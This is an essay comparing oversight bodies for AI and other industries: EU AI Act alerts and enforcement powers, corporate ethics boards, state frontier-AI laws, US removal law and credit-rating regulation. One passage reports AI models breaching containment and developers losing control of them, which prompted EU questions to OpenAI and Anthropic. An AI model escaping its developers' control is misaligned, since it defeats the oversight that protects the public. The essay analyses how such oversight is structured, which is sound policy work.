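The panel's main formal power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). A model meets those conditions if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

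The second ground matters most for models below the threshold, because providers of models above it must notify the Commission themselves. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and its provider then has extra duties to assess risks and report serious incidents.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. If they need documents from the provider for one of the panel's tasks, the rapporteur (the member leading the work) can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them, provided at least a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide and must explain a refusal. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see what the provider sends, so the other members may have to rely partly on their colleagues' account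 when they vote on an alert.

Sending the alert takes a majority of all members, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If 15 members miss the vote, 31 of the remaining 45, or 69%, have to be in favour. Meta's Oversight Board counts only the members present. The regulation allows the panel's rules to provide for a silence procedure, in which members who don't object count as agreeing, and adopting one could make a majority easier to reach.

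The alert has to name a contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons, but it doesn't have to propose a remedy. For the invented model, the panel could report the 6 successes in 10 runs and explain why they suggest a danger to European networks, without saying whether a three-month delay would be enough.

The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use the Commission's powers to request information, evaluate the model or require the provider to act. It can ask the panel for more information first, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. It must inform the AI Board before using any of these powers. If it decides to use none of them, it must close the alert.

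The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert. This is odd, because the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help, and an alert is usually more serious than either. Public reasons could reveal trade secrets, but the office could give them privately to the panel, whose members have signed declarations of confidentiality. According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the Act's operative text permits and does not require the Commission to follow up.

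The Commission had not announced any alert by late November 2026. The panel could have sent one without the public knowing, because it sends alerts through a secure interface and the regulation does not clearly require anyone to publish them. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts to monitor general-purpose models until its full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of the 12 months before August 2026.

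The panel has meanwhile influenced enforcement by a less formal route. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. This was probably quicker than gathering 31 votes, but outsiders can't tell which questions the panel suggested or whether the AI Office dropped any.

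### Advisers who also investigate

The Scientific Panel is a hybrid because its members can do more than advise. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. When the AI Office acts on an alert, a rapporteur and two contributors advise the Commission on the measures. The same 60 people can therefore raise a suspicion, test whether it is right and recommend the response.

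Suppose a member drafts an alert about the invented model and the Commission then appoints her to evaluate it. If the model fails in all ten runs, it will appear to her 59 colleagues that she raised a false alarm. She therefore has a reason to find the model dangerous, much as officials who had cleared it would have a reason to find it safe.

The regulation addresses only part of this problem. Before appointing a member as an evaluator, the Commission must consider whether the job would compromise the member's existing work for the panel. If it would, another member takes over that work. This protects the panel's advice, but doesn't expressly stop a member who has already taken a position on a model from evaluating it. The Commission could add a rule that nobody who drafted an alert may evaluate the model it concerns. Excluding everyone who voted for the alert would go too far, because it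 would rule out at least half the panel, and only a few of the rest may know how to test a model for cyberattacks.

Combining the roles also has advantages. The people who spotted a danger know best what to test for, and the Commission would have trouble finding another 60 qualified experts with no ties to AI companies. I expect pay to be a bigger problem. The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to tasks requested by the AI Office, but the regulation provides no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Members with full-time jobs elsewhere may therefore put the Commission's questions ahead of their own.

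### Whether the EU bodies overlap

Claudio Novelli and four co-authors criticised this structure in 2024, before the Commission had appointed the Forum or the Panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Robust governance for the AI Act* (2024), they saw no clear reason to have both and proposed merging them so that scientists, companies and civil society would deliberate together. They also pointed out that the Panel advises the AI Office, which has no vote on the AI Board, so the Panel's advice may carry little weight with governments.

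Merging the Panel and the Forum would remove some duplication, but it would undermine the alerts. A merged body with all the current members would have 234 seats. The Forum's 174 members, some of whom represent companies that sell AI, could then outvote the scientists on whether a model was dangerous. The rules that keep the Panel's experts independent of providers would lose most of their purpose.

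Novelli and his co-authors also suggested a milder alternative, in which the two bodies would keep separate tasks but publish a joint annual report. This would take little effort and would not change the alerts. The two bodies' work overlaps somewhat. On 16 November 2026 the Forum discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its advice, and a week later the Panel discussed its work on loss of control, which largely concerns agents. The leaders of the Panel and the AI Board had attended the Forum's meeting to explain what their bodies did, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

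### Ethics boards inside and outside companies

A company can give its advisers as much or as little power as it likes. Schuett and colleagues set out five questions for a company setting up an AI ethics board: what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. The answers affect one another. An internal board of employees can more easily learn what the company is doing, but managers can disband it. An external board can criticise the company more freely, but depends on what the company chooses to tell it.

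In March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council of eight people, who were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Employees petitioned against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met or given any advice, so the case does not show whether Google would have listened. It does support the recommendation by Schuett and colleagues that the people who choose a board's first members have enough time and expertise to choose well.

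Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer. It reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has committed to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts. Meta funds the board through a trust, several years in advance, so it can't quickly cut the budget in response to a ruling it dislikes. The board's policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta has committed to answer them publicly within 60 days.

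In a 2023 case, the board ruled that Meta must remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

By late 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had implemented or made progress on about three quarters of them. Like the US transport safety board's similar figure, this may be high partly because the advisers favoured recommendations they expected to be accepted, and "progress" can mean very little. The count also leaves out decisions on which Meta never sought advice. A duty to respond is of limited use in those cases, because the advisers hear about the policy at the same time as everyone else. In January 2025, for example, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in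 the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily.

### Whether a company board's decisions should bind

Schuett and colleagues think a board with binding powers would probably reduce risks more than an advisory one and be a more credible commitment to safety, but they expect many companies to refuse. Cost may be the reason. If a company expects its board to delay one release in 20, and each delay costs £200 million, the board's power costs the company an average of £10 million per release. The company will grant that power only if the extra trust from customers and regulators is worth more. Removing one post costs Meta almost nothing, which may be why it accepted binding rulings on posts but not on policy.

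Some arrangements lie between advice and a veto. For example, a contract could let the company's directors override the ethics board only with a majority at least as large as the ethics board's own. If eight of the ten ethics board members voted to delay a model, at least 80% of the directors would have to vote to release it. The directors would still make the final decision, but could not easily ignore a nearly unanimous ethics board. Even if the contract is binding, a company that breaks it may only have to pay damages.

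Schuett and colleagues considered it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. OpenAI avoided this difficulty by using a committee of its own directors. It set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, and OpenAI gave the committee the authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California kept the committee under the non-profit foundation that controls the company. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

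That power gives the committee something close to binding authority within OpenAI, but none over anyone else. The commitments to two states also make it harder for OpenAI to abolish the committee quietly, as Google did with its council. But outsiders can't tell how the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that its proceedings were confidential, and declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release. Meta's board has less power over its company's main decisions, but it publishes its rulings, so outsiders can judge them.

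### A comparison from American criminal justice

Public bodies have a longer record of advising without binding powers. In *AI in Criminal Justice*, a Stanford Law School report, Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026) looked for models of a body that could help American police forces and courts assess the AI tools that vendors sell them. They compared federal advisory committees, agencies that work for Congress, sentencing commissions and congressional committees on ease of creation, expertise, transparency, stability, influence and speed of response.

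No type of advisory body did well on all six criteria. A government can set up an advisory committee quickly but can also let it lapse, as happened to the National Commission on Forensic Science. Agencies that work for Congress have more expert staff, and one of them, the Government Accountability Office, can influence other agencies because they have to respond to its recommendations. But agencies that work for Congress are remote from daily police work, and Congress can close them, as it did with its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

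Astrachan and colleagues found that sentencing commissions strike the best balance. These commissions combine members from different parts of the justice system with permanent research staff, and they revise their guidelines as results come in. Astrachan and colleagues concluded that a body can have real influence without binding authority if, for example, agencies must respond to it or funding depends on following its standards. This is plausible, but a poor police department that needs the funding can have little choice but to follow the standards, which makes them binding in practice.

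The federal sentencing guidelines also give some idea of how much more influence guidance has when it is binding. They bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Judges must still calculate the recommended range and explain any sentence outside it, much as under a comply-or-explain rule. The share of sentences within the range fell from about 72% shortly before the change to about 62% soon after, and to less than half within a decade. Judges' new freedom accounts for only part of the fall, because prosecutors had asked for many of the lower sentences. Even so, the guidelines kept much of their influence at first and lost more as judges got used to departing from them.

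## Bodies that make binding decisions about AI

American judges could depart from the sentencing guidelines once they became advisory, but a company that receives a binding order has to obey it, persuade a court to cancel it, or pay the penalty. The most important powers over AI are to compel a company to hand over information, to order changes to a model or its safeguards, to stop or reverse a release, and to fine a company that refuses. A body can have one of these powers without the others. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence from an airline but can't ground a plane.

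Some of these powers come from laws that legislatures wrote for other purposes. The US Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its Grok tool under the EU's law on online platforms. The EU's AI Act is unusual in giving one authority all four powers over AI models themselves.

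### The Commission's powers, from questions to fines

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must entrust this work to its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

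Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documents that a provider must already keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. For the model in the invented test, it would probably start by asking for the company's own results on cyberattacks. The company would risk punishment if it sent only the good results, because the Act penalizes incomplete and misleading answers as well as refusals.

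The AI Office can test the model itself if the documents don't show whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. The Commission can then demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including access to source code. In its request, the Commission must give reasons, set a deadline and state the fine for refusing.

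According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such a request is an order in substance, because a provider that ignores it can be fined. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat this condition for a withdrawal, even though that is more drastic. It requires only that any measure be necessary and appropriate, though a court would presumably want strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal.

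During talks, a provider can also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. In the invented test, the company might promise a new filter and avoid the three-month delay. This would be quick, but if the talks stayed confidential, outsiders might never learn that the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 runs.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If it expected to earn €500 million from its new model in three months, it might find it profitable to ignore an order to delay the model, even after paying the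 fine. A second refusal could bring a second fine, and few large companies would want to defy the Commission openly, but a fine of this size may not be enough on its own to make a company comply.

As far as is publicly known, the European Commission has used these powers mildly. By early December, the strongest step it had made public was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and there was no sign of a fine or a forced withdrawal. Before August, it had said that it might intensify its technical talks with providers. If a provider strengthens its safeguards after such talks, the public may be safer, but courts have no decision to review and outsiders have little to assess.

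### One office with several roles

The AI Office also organised the writing of the code of practice for general-purpose models. It recruited independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people took part. The code came out in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Commission warns in its guidelines that providers who don't sign the code may receive more requests for information and access. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made under the code. The code is therefore influential partly because of the powers of the office that organised it.

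Suppose the company in the invented test had signed the code and followed it fully. A result of 6 in 10 would then suggest that the code demanded too little. The officials evaluating the model would be criticising a code that their own office had organised and the Commission had declared adequate, so they would have a reason to play down the result or look for a step the company had missed. If the company had refused to sign, they might instead be tempted to treat a bad result as proof that it should have signed.

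The AI Office also promotes AI, since some of its units support European research and industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power. However, most of the frontier models the office evaluates are American. Wanting to help European industry would probably make it too strict with those models, and too lenient only with a European developer such as Mistral.

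The best argument for keeping these roles together is that few people know how to test a frontier model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Splitting a small team between two institutions would leave both short of experts. Keeping the roles together also means the Commission can't blame an outside tester if a dangerous model stays on the market.

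Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compared three ways of organising the Act's governance at EU level: inside the Commission, in a separate agency, or in a Commission department working with one or more agencies. They favoured the third as the most robust. An agency could then test models while the Commission kept the power to fine. The shortage of experts is a good reason not to do this yet, but that reason will weaken if the AI Office grows.

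The Act has several safeguards against misuse of these combined powers. National governments can object to a weak case when the office consults the AI Board. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation, though the Commission chooses them. Providers also have the procedural rights of companies under EU product law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These rights require the Commission to give its reasons and normally to hear the company before it acts. But the Act does not require the staff who evaluated a model to stay out of the decision to fine its provider.

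Judges provide the strongest safeguard. The Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act and has unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* explains, so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Menarini* (2011) that one authority may both investigate a company and fine it if a court can fully review the result. Court review works better for fines than for orders to withdraw a model. A company can recover a fine after three years in court, but winning helps little if the withdrawn model is obsolete by then. The company can ask the court to suspend the order, but would have to show that the harm was urgent.

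### Certifiers and consultants

The Act separates roles more strictly for high-risk AI systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or help run medical devices. Some of these systems need a certificate from an independent testing firm (a "notified body"). A national notifying authority decides which firms are competent to issue certificates, and a market surveillance authority checks products once they are on sale.

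Notifying authorities may not do certification work or sell consultancy. Within each authority, the people who assess a testing firm may not also decide whether to approve it. Testing firms must be independent of the providers whose systems they assess and of those providers' competitors. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 31*, they may not do anything that could compromise their judgment, particularly consultancy. A firm that had advised a company on how to pass would be assessing its own advice.

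These rules address one conflict of interest, but another remains because the provider still chooses and pays the firm, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. A notifying authority can withdraw its approval from a firm that is too lenient, but only if it detects the leniency.

The Act also allows some roles to overlap. Article 70, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, lets a member state give the notifying and market surveillance tasks to the same authority if it acts impartially. And when police or immigration authorities want to use a high-risk system that needs a certificate, the market surveillance authority certifies it. This keeps sensitive police systems away from private firms, but if the system later proves faulty, the authority has to investigate a product it approved. None of this has been tested in practice, because the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk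 rules until December 2027 or, for systems built into regulated products, August 2028.

### California and New York

California divides reporting, advice and enforcement among three institutions. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

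California's arrangement almost fully separates evidence, advice and enforcement, but it may do little to encourage candour. The state's emergency office keeps incident reports out of public records, but it can pass them to other state agencies, presumably including the Attorney General's office. NASA can't do this with the anonymous reports it receives from pilots. An incident isn't itself a violation, but a report might reveal that the developer broke its own published safety framework, which is a violation. A developer's lawyers will read the report as carefully as if it were going straight to the Attorney General.

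New York first planned to send reports under its RAISE Act to the state's Attorney General. The final version sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

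Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the new office reviews incident reports, which developers must send within 72 hours, and recommends updates to the law. It can also make rules, including new reporting requirements. The Attorney General sues for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The office must consider passing reports to the Attorney General, so developers have about as much reason to be guarded as in California.

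The developers pay the office's costs, in shares that the department sets. The office won't lose this income if it displeases them, unless they leave New York, whereas the opt-in clearinghouse that two researchers proposed for American auditors could. No large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the office has no express power to refuse permission because a model is dangerous. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes.

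| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can require access to test a model | The Commission | Nobody | Nobody expressly |
| Who pursues the main penalties | The Commission, by its own decision | The Attorney General, in court | The Attorney General, in court |
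| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Express power to have a model withdrawn | Yes | No | No |

In either state, the response to the invented test would depend on the company's own safety framework. If the framework promised to delay any model that could complete a cyberattack, the Attorney General could sue the company for breaking that promise. If it made no such promise, the company could publish its assessment and release the model. The company therefore sets much of its own standard, and a cautious framework exposes it to more lawsuits than a vague one. The annual audits in Illinois will have the same limitation.

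### What the EU may delegate to an agency

If the EU moved enforcement from the Commission to a new agency, Court of Justice case law would limit the agency's powers. The limit comes from a case brought by Meroni, an Italian steelmaker. In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies run a fund that used charges on steelmakers to hold down the price of imported scrap. Meroni challenged a demand for payment and won.

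The European Court of Justice held in *Meroni* (1958) that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if others can check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because that would let the other body make policy, a responsibility the treaties did not give it. By that standard, an agency could probably measure how often a model completes a cyberattack, but it probably could not have an open-ended power to decide which AI risks Europeans should accept.

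The court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. After the financial crisis, EU legislators had let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The court disagreed because ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability crossed borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies, and its measures expired after three months unless it renewed them.

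A narrow emergency power over AI models might pass the same test. Legislators could let an agency suspend a model for three months if the model's success rate exceeded a threshold set in advance. They would have to choose the threshold themselves, and that choice involves most of the value judgment. They would also have to keep changing it as tests improved, and EU legislation is slow. ESMA has used its power sparingly. When markets fell in March 2020, it lowered the size at which traders had to disclose short positions, while several national authorities banned short selling.

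The AI Office avoids the problem because it is legally part of the Commission, so the Commission does not have to delegate power to an outside body. This gives EU legislators a practical reason to put broad enforcement powers inside the Commission, whatever they think about combining roles. *Meroni* is much less of an obstacle to moving testing out of the Commission, since a test report does not decide policy or bind anyone.

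### Trump v. Slaughter

In the United States, the main legal question is whether the President can dismiss the people who hold binding authority. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, with five commissioners whom the President could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld these limits on removal.

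In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that FTC commissioners' protection from removal violates the separation of powers. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to remove at will anyone else who exercises it. The majority considered three of the FTC's activities executive: writing rules with the force of law, deciding cases against companies in-house and suing them in federal court. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the observation that a body with no executive power may fall outside the rule.

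The U.S. Supreme Court majority did not define executive power. It left open whether some offices that Congress creates have none, citing an earlier contrast between suing to enforce the law and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. It also left open the position of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and of bodies that do work traditionally done outside the executive branch.

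Its example of such a body was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Ballotpedia reports that on the same day, the court voted 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* to uphold an injunction that kept Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, in office while her case continued. Talking Points Memo reported that Justice Amy Coney Barrett found this "in serious tension with" the *Slaughter* ruling. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) suggests that the bank may be a unique exception because it rests on a long history of independent national banks. An AI regulator would have no such history.

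If Congress gave a federal AI authority the power to make rules and fine developers, the President could therefore almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. The majority saw this as an advantage, because voters would know whom to blame. It also argued that agencies independent of the President are still subject to politics and often answer more to Congress. Both points have some force as arguments about who should make decisions, but neither is a reason to think that test results become more accurate when testers fear dismissal.

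### Whether evidence is safer outside the enforcer

US law gives some support to the view that binding power brings political control, and that governments should therefore keep the people who produce evidence out of the body that enforces decisions. If the institute in the invented test belonged to an American authority that could block models, the President could dismiss the institute's leaders through that authority. If the institute only investigated and reported, Congress could at least argue that its leaders deserved protection from dismissal.

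Only Congress can remove the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that because Congress had this removal power, it could not let the official decide on binding budget cuts. The office can be independent of the President as long as it doesn't execute the law. A testing institute that worked for Congress could probably have the same independence, though Congress might close it, as it closed its Office of Technology Assessment.

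Recent dismissals suggest that having no power offers a body little protection in practice. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The bureau can't order anyone to do anything, but its politically damaging figures were enough to prompt the dismissal. Three months earlier he had removed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can't regulate either, though it does decide appeals from pilots whose licences the aviation regulator has suspended. Even so, the removal shows that a President need not wait for a court to decide which bodies are exempt.

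The US testing centre is just as exposed, because its officials answer to a politically appointed Commerce Secretary. *Slaughter* leaves room for Congress to try to protect a body without binding powers, but the ruling doesn't itself protect the centre, and Congress would have to pass a law. Even then, the centre's budget, appointments and access to models would remain open to political pressure.

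In Europe, bodies with binding power aren't always under political control. In 2010 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to free its data protection authorities from state supervision, even though these authorities can give orders to companies. The AI Act also requires the national authorities that enforce it to act independently. The inference from binding power to political control therefore holds fairly well for US law on dismissals, but poorly as a general rule. Influential evidence attracts political pressure whichever body produces it. Moving the testers out of the enforcement body removes one route for that pressure, but protects them only if the new body has its own funding and its leaders are secure in their posts.

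### Dividing the work inside an enforcer

Legislators can keep investigators and decision-makers in one body but forbid the same people to do both jobs. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 does this for federal agencies that hold formal hearings. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings. Investigators also may not supervise the official who presides over the hearing.

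One of the rule's two large exceptions is for applications for a first licence. If Congress required developers to get a licence for each frontier model, the testers could advise privately on whether to grant it. If the agency later moved to revoke the licence in a formal hearing, the staff who had investigated the model would have to stay out of the decision. This division is reasonable because an applicant isn't accused of anything, and the agency needs its experts most when it first sees a model.

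The other exception covers the heads of the agency. FTC commissioners vote on whether to bring a case and may later judge it on appeal. In 2015 Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, pointed out that for nearly two decades the commission had found companies liable in every such appeal, even when its own judge had cleared them. That record could reflect bias, but it could also mean that the commissioners approved only strong cases. The Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a case about a medical licensing board, that combining the two functions is not unconstitutional in itself.

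British financial regulation went further and gave decisions on penalties to a separate committee. Under a law of 2000, the people who decide on a penalty must include someone who was not directly involved in establishing the evidence. The regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set up the Regulatory Decisions Committee, which heard cases brought by FSA investigators and decided whether to fine a company. The committee worked outside the FSA's management. Its members came mostly from business and public life, and only its chair was an FSA employee.

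The FSA decided to fine the insurer Legal & General £1.1 million for selling unsuitable mortgage investments in the late 1990s. In January 2005 an independent tribunal upheld some of the criticism of the company's procedures, but found that the FSA had not proved widespread mis-selling. The FSA had extrapolated from a small sample of sales, which did not convince the tribunal. It later cut the fine to £575,000.

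The tribunal also criticised how the committee had reached its decision. Investigators could discuss a case with the committee without the company present, and the committee relied on the enforcement division for legal advice. Although the committee was formally separate from the division, it heard much of the argument from one side. After a review in 2005, the FSA gave the committee its own lawyers, stopped the private meetings and required investigators to disclose to the company their substantive communications with the committee. These changes addressed the problems directly and cost far less than a new institution.

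In 2021 the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, narrowed the committee's role because it wanted faster decisions, made by people closer to its daily supervision. Senior staff took over decisions such as refusing or cancelling a firm's authorisation and imposing urgent restrictions on its business. The committee kept contested cases in which the regulator wanted to fine a firm or ban someone from the industry. Some firms and lawyers objected, correctly, that the new decision-makers would be less independent, but a firm can still take its case to a tribunal.

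It also makes sense to divide an AI regulator's work by how quickly each decision must be made. A model that can carry out cyberattacks may do most of its damage in the first weeks, so officials who work closely with the testers should be able to restrict it quickly, subject to review soon afterwards. A fine for hiding test results can wait six months while people who had no part in the evaluation hear both sides. The Commission could separate these roles within the AI Office without amending the AI Act. It would assign one group of staff to evaluate a model and another to draft the decision on a fine, and give the provider a record of communications between the two groups.

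## Ratings, stress tests and recommendations in financial regulation

British investigators have to convince the Regulatory Decisions Committee before their evidence can lead to a fine. Elsewhere in financial regulation, evidence can change a firm's legal position without anyone ruling on its case. For decades, private companies' credit ratings of a bond helped determine how much capital an American broker had to hold against it. The results of a central bank's stress-test models still set part of each large bank's capital requirement. Other bodies that monitor the financial system can only make recommendations and depend on regulators or governments to act on them.

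### How ratings acquired legal force

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Bonds rated below BBB, the fourth-highest grade, are called "junk". The agencies insist that ratings are opinions, not advice to buy or sell, so ratings serve as evidence. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) attached legal consequences to them. Brokers already had to hold capital against possible losses on their bonds, and the SEC let them hold less if two "nationally recognized" agencies had given a bond one of their top four grades. Other regulators copied the idea for banks and money market funds, and in 1989 Congress barred savings banks from buying junk bonds.

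Under a rule that American bank regulators adopted in 2001, the capital a bank needed for loan-backed securities depended on the grade.

| Rating | Capital required per $100 |
|---|---|
| AAA or AA | $1.60 |
| A | $4 |
| BBB | $8 |
| BB | $16 |

A bank needed $4 of shareholders' money for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held. If it sold $1 billion of those loans and bought triple-A securities backed by similar ones, its requirement fell from $40 million to $16 million. If shareholders' money cost the bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the swap saved it about $1.9 million a year, whether or not the rating was accurate. A bank that doubted the rating could therefore still want the securities. The economists Opp, Opp and Harris showed in a 2013 model that once this regulatory benefit is large enough, a rating agency earns most by giving high ratings without examining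 the securities closely.

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, but S&P didn't until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that between those changes, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P on average, and that the gap closed once issuers paid S&P too. The SEC's rule came a year after S&P's switch, but it treated both agencies alike, so it doesn't easily explain why S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's.

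### What happened to the triple-A mortgage securities

In the 2000s banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on each pool in layers, or tranches. The bottom layers took the first losses, so a rating agency could give the top layer a triple-A even if many of the borrowers were risky. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A that year. The problem went beyond home loans. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches of loan-backed securities that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third had carried a triple-A.

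According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three largest rating agencies increased their combined annual revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products. A few investment banks brought them much of this work, so an agency that offended one of them could lose many contracts.

Honest error also played a part, since the agencies' models gave little weight to the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices, but it does not easily explain everything. Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (securities built from other debts) and found that one leading agency had often allowed a larger triple-A layer than its main model supported. The agency made the biggest adjustments where the model supported the smallest layers, and the securities with bigger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

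A downgraded security does not always lose money. Ospina and Uhlig calculated that mortgage securities rated triple-A had lost an average of only 2.3% by the end of 2013, although their figure excludes collateralised debt obligations, many of which did far worse. That average loss is modest, but it exceeds the $1.60 in capital per $100 that banks had to hold against these securities, and every bank that followed the rule was exposed to the rating agencies' mistake.

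### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the crisis, ordered federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules and substitute their own credit standards. The SEC changed the 1975 brokers' rule in December 2013. Brokers and banks now have to judge for themselves whether a bond is safe enough for the lighter treatment, and examiners can question their judgment. For loan-backed securities, bank regulators wrote a formula based mainly on how much loss other investors would absorb first and how many of the loans are in arrears. Anyone can check the formula, and an issuer can't shop around for a more lenient one. But it is crude, because it treats two pools of home loans alike if borrowers in both are up to date on payments, even if one group is much more likely to lose their jobs.

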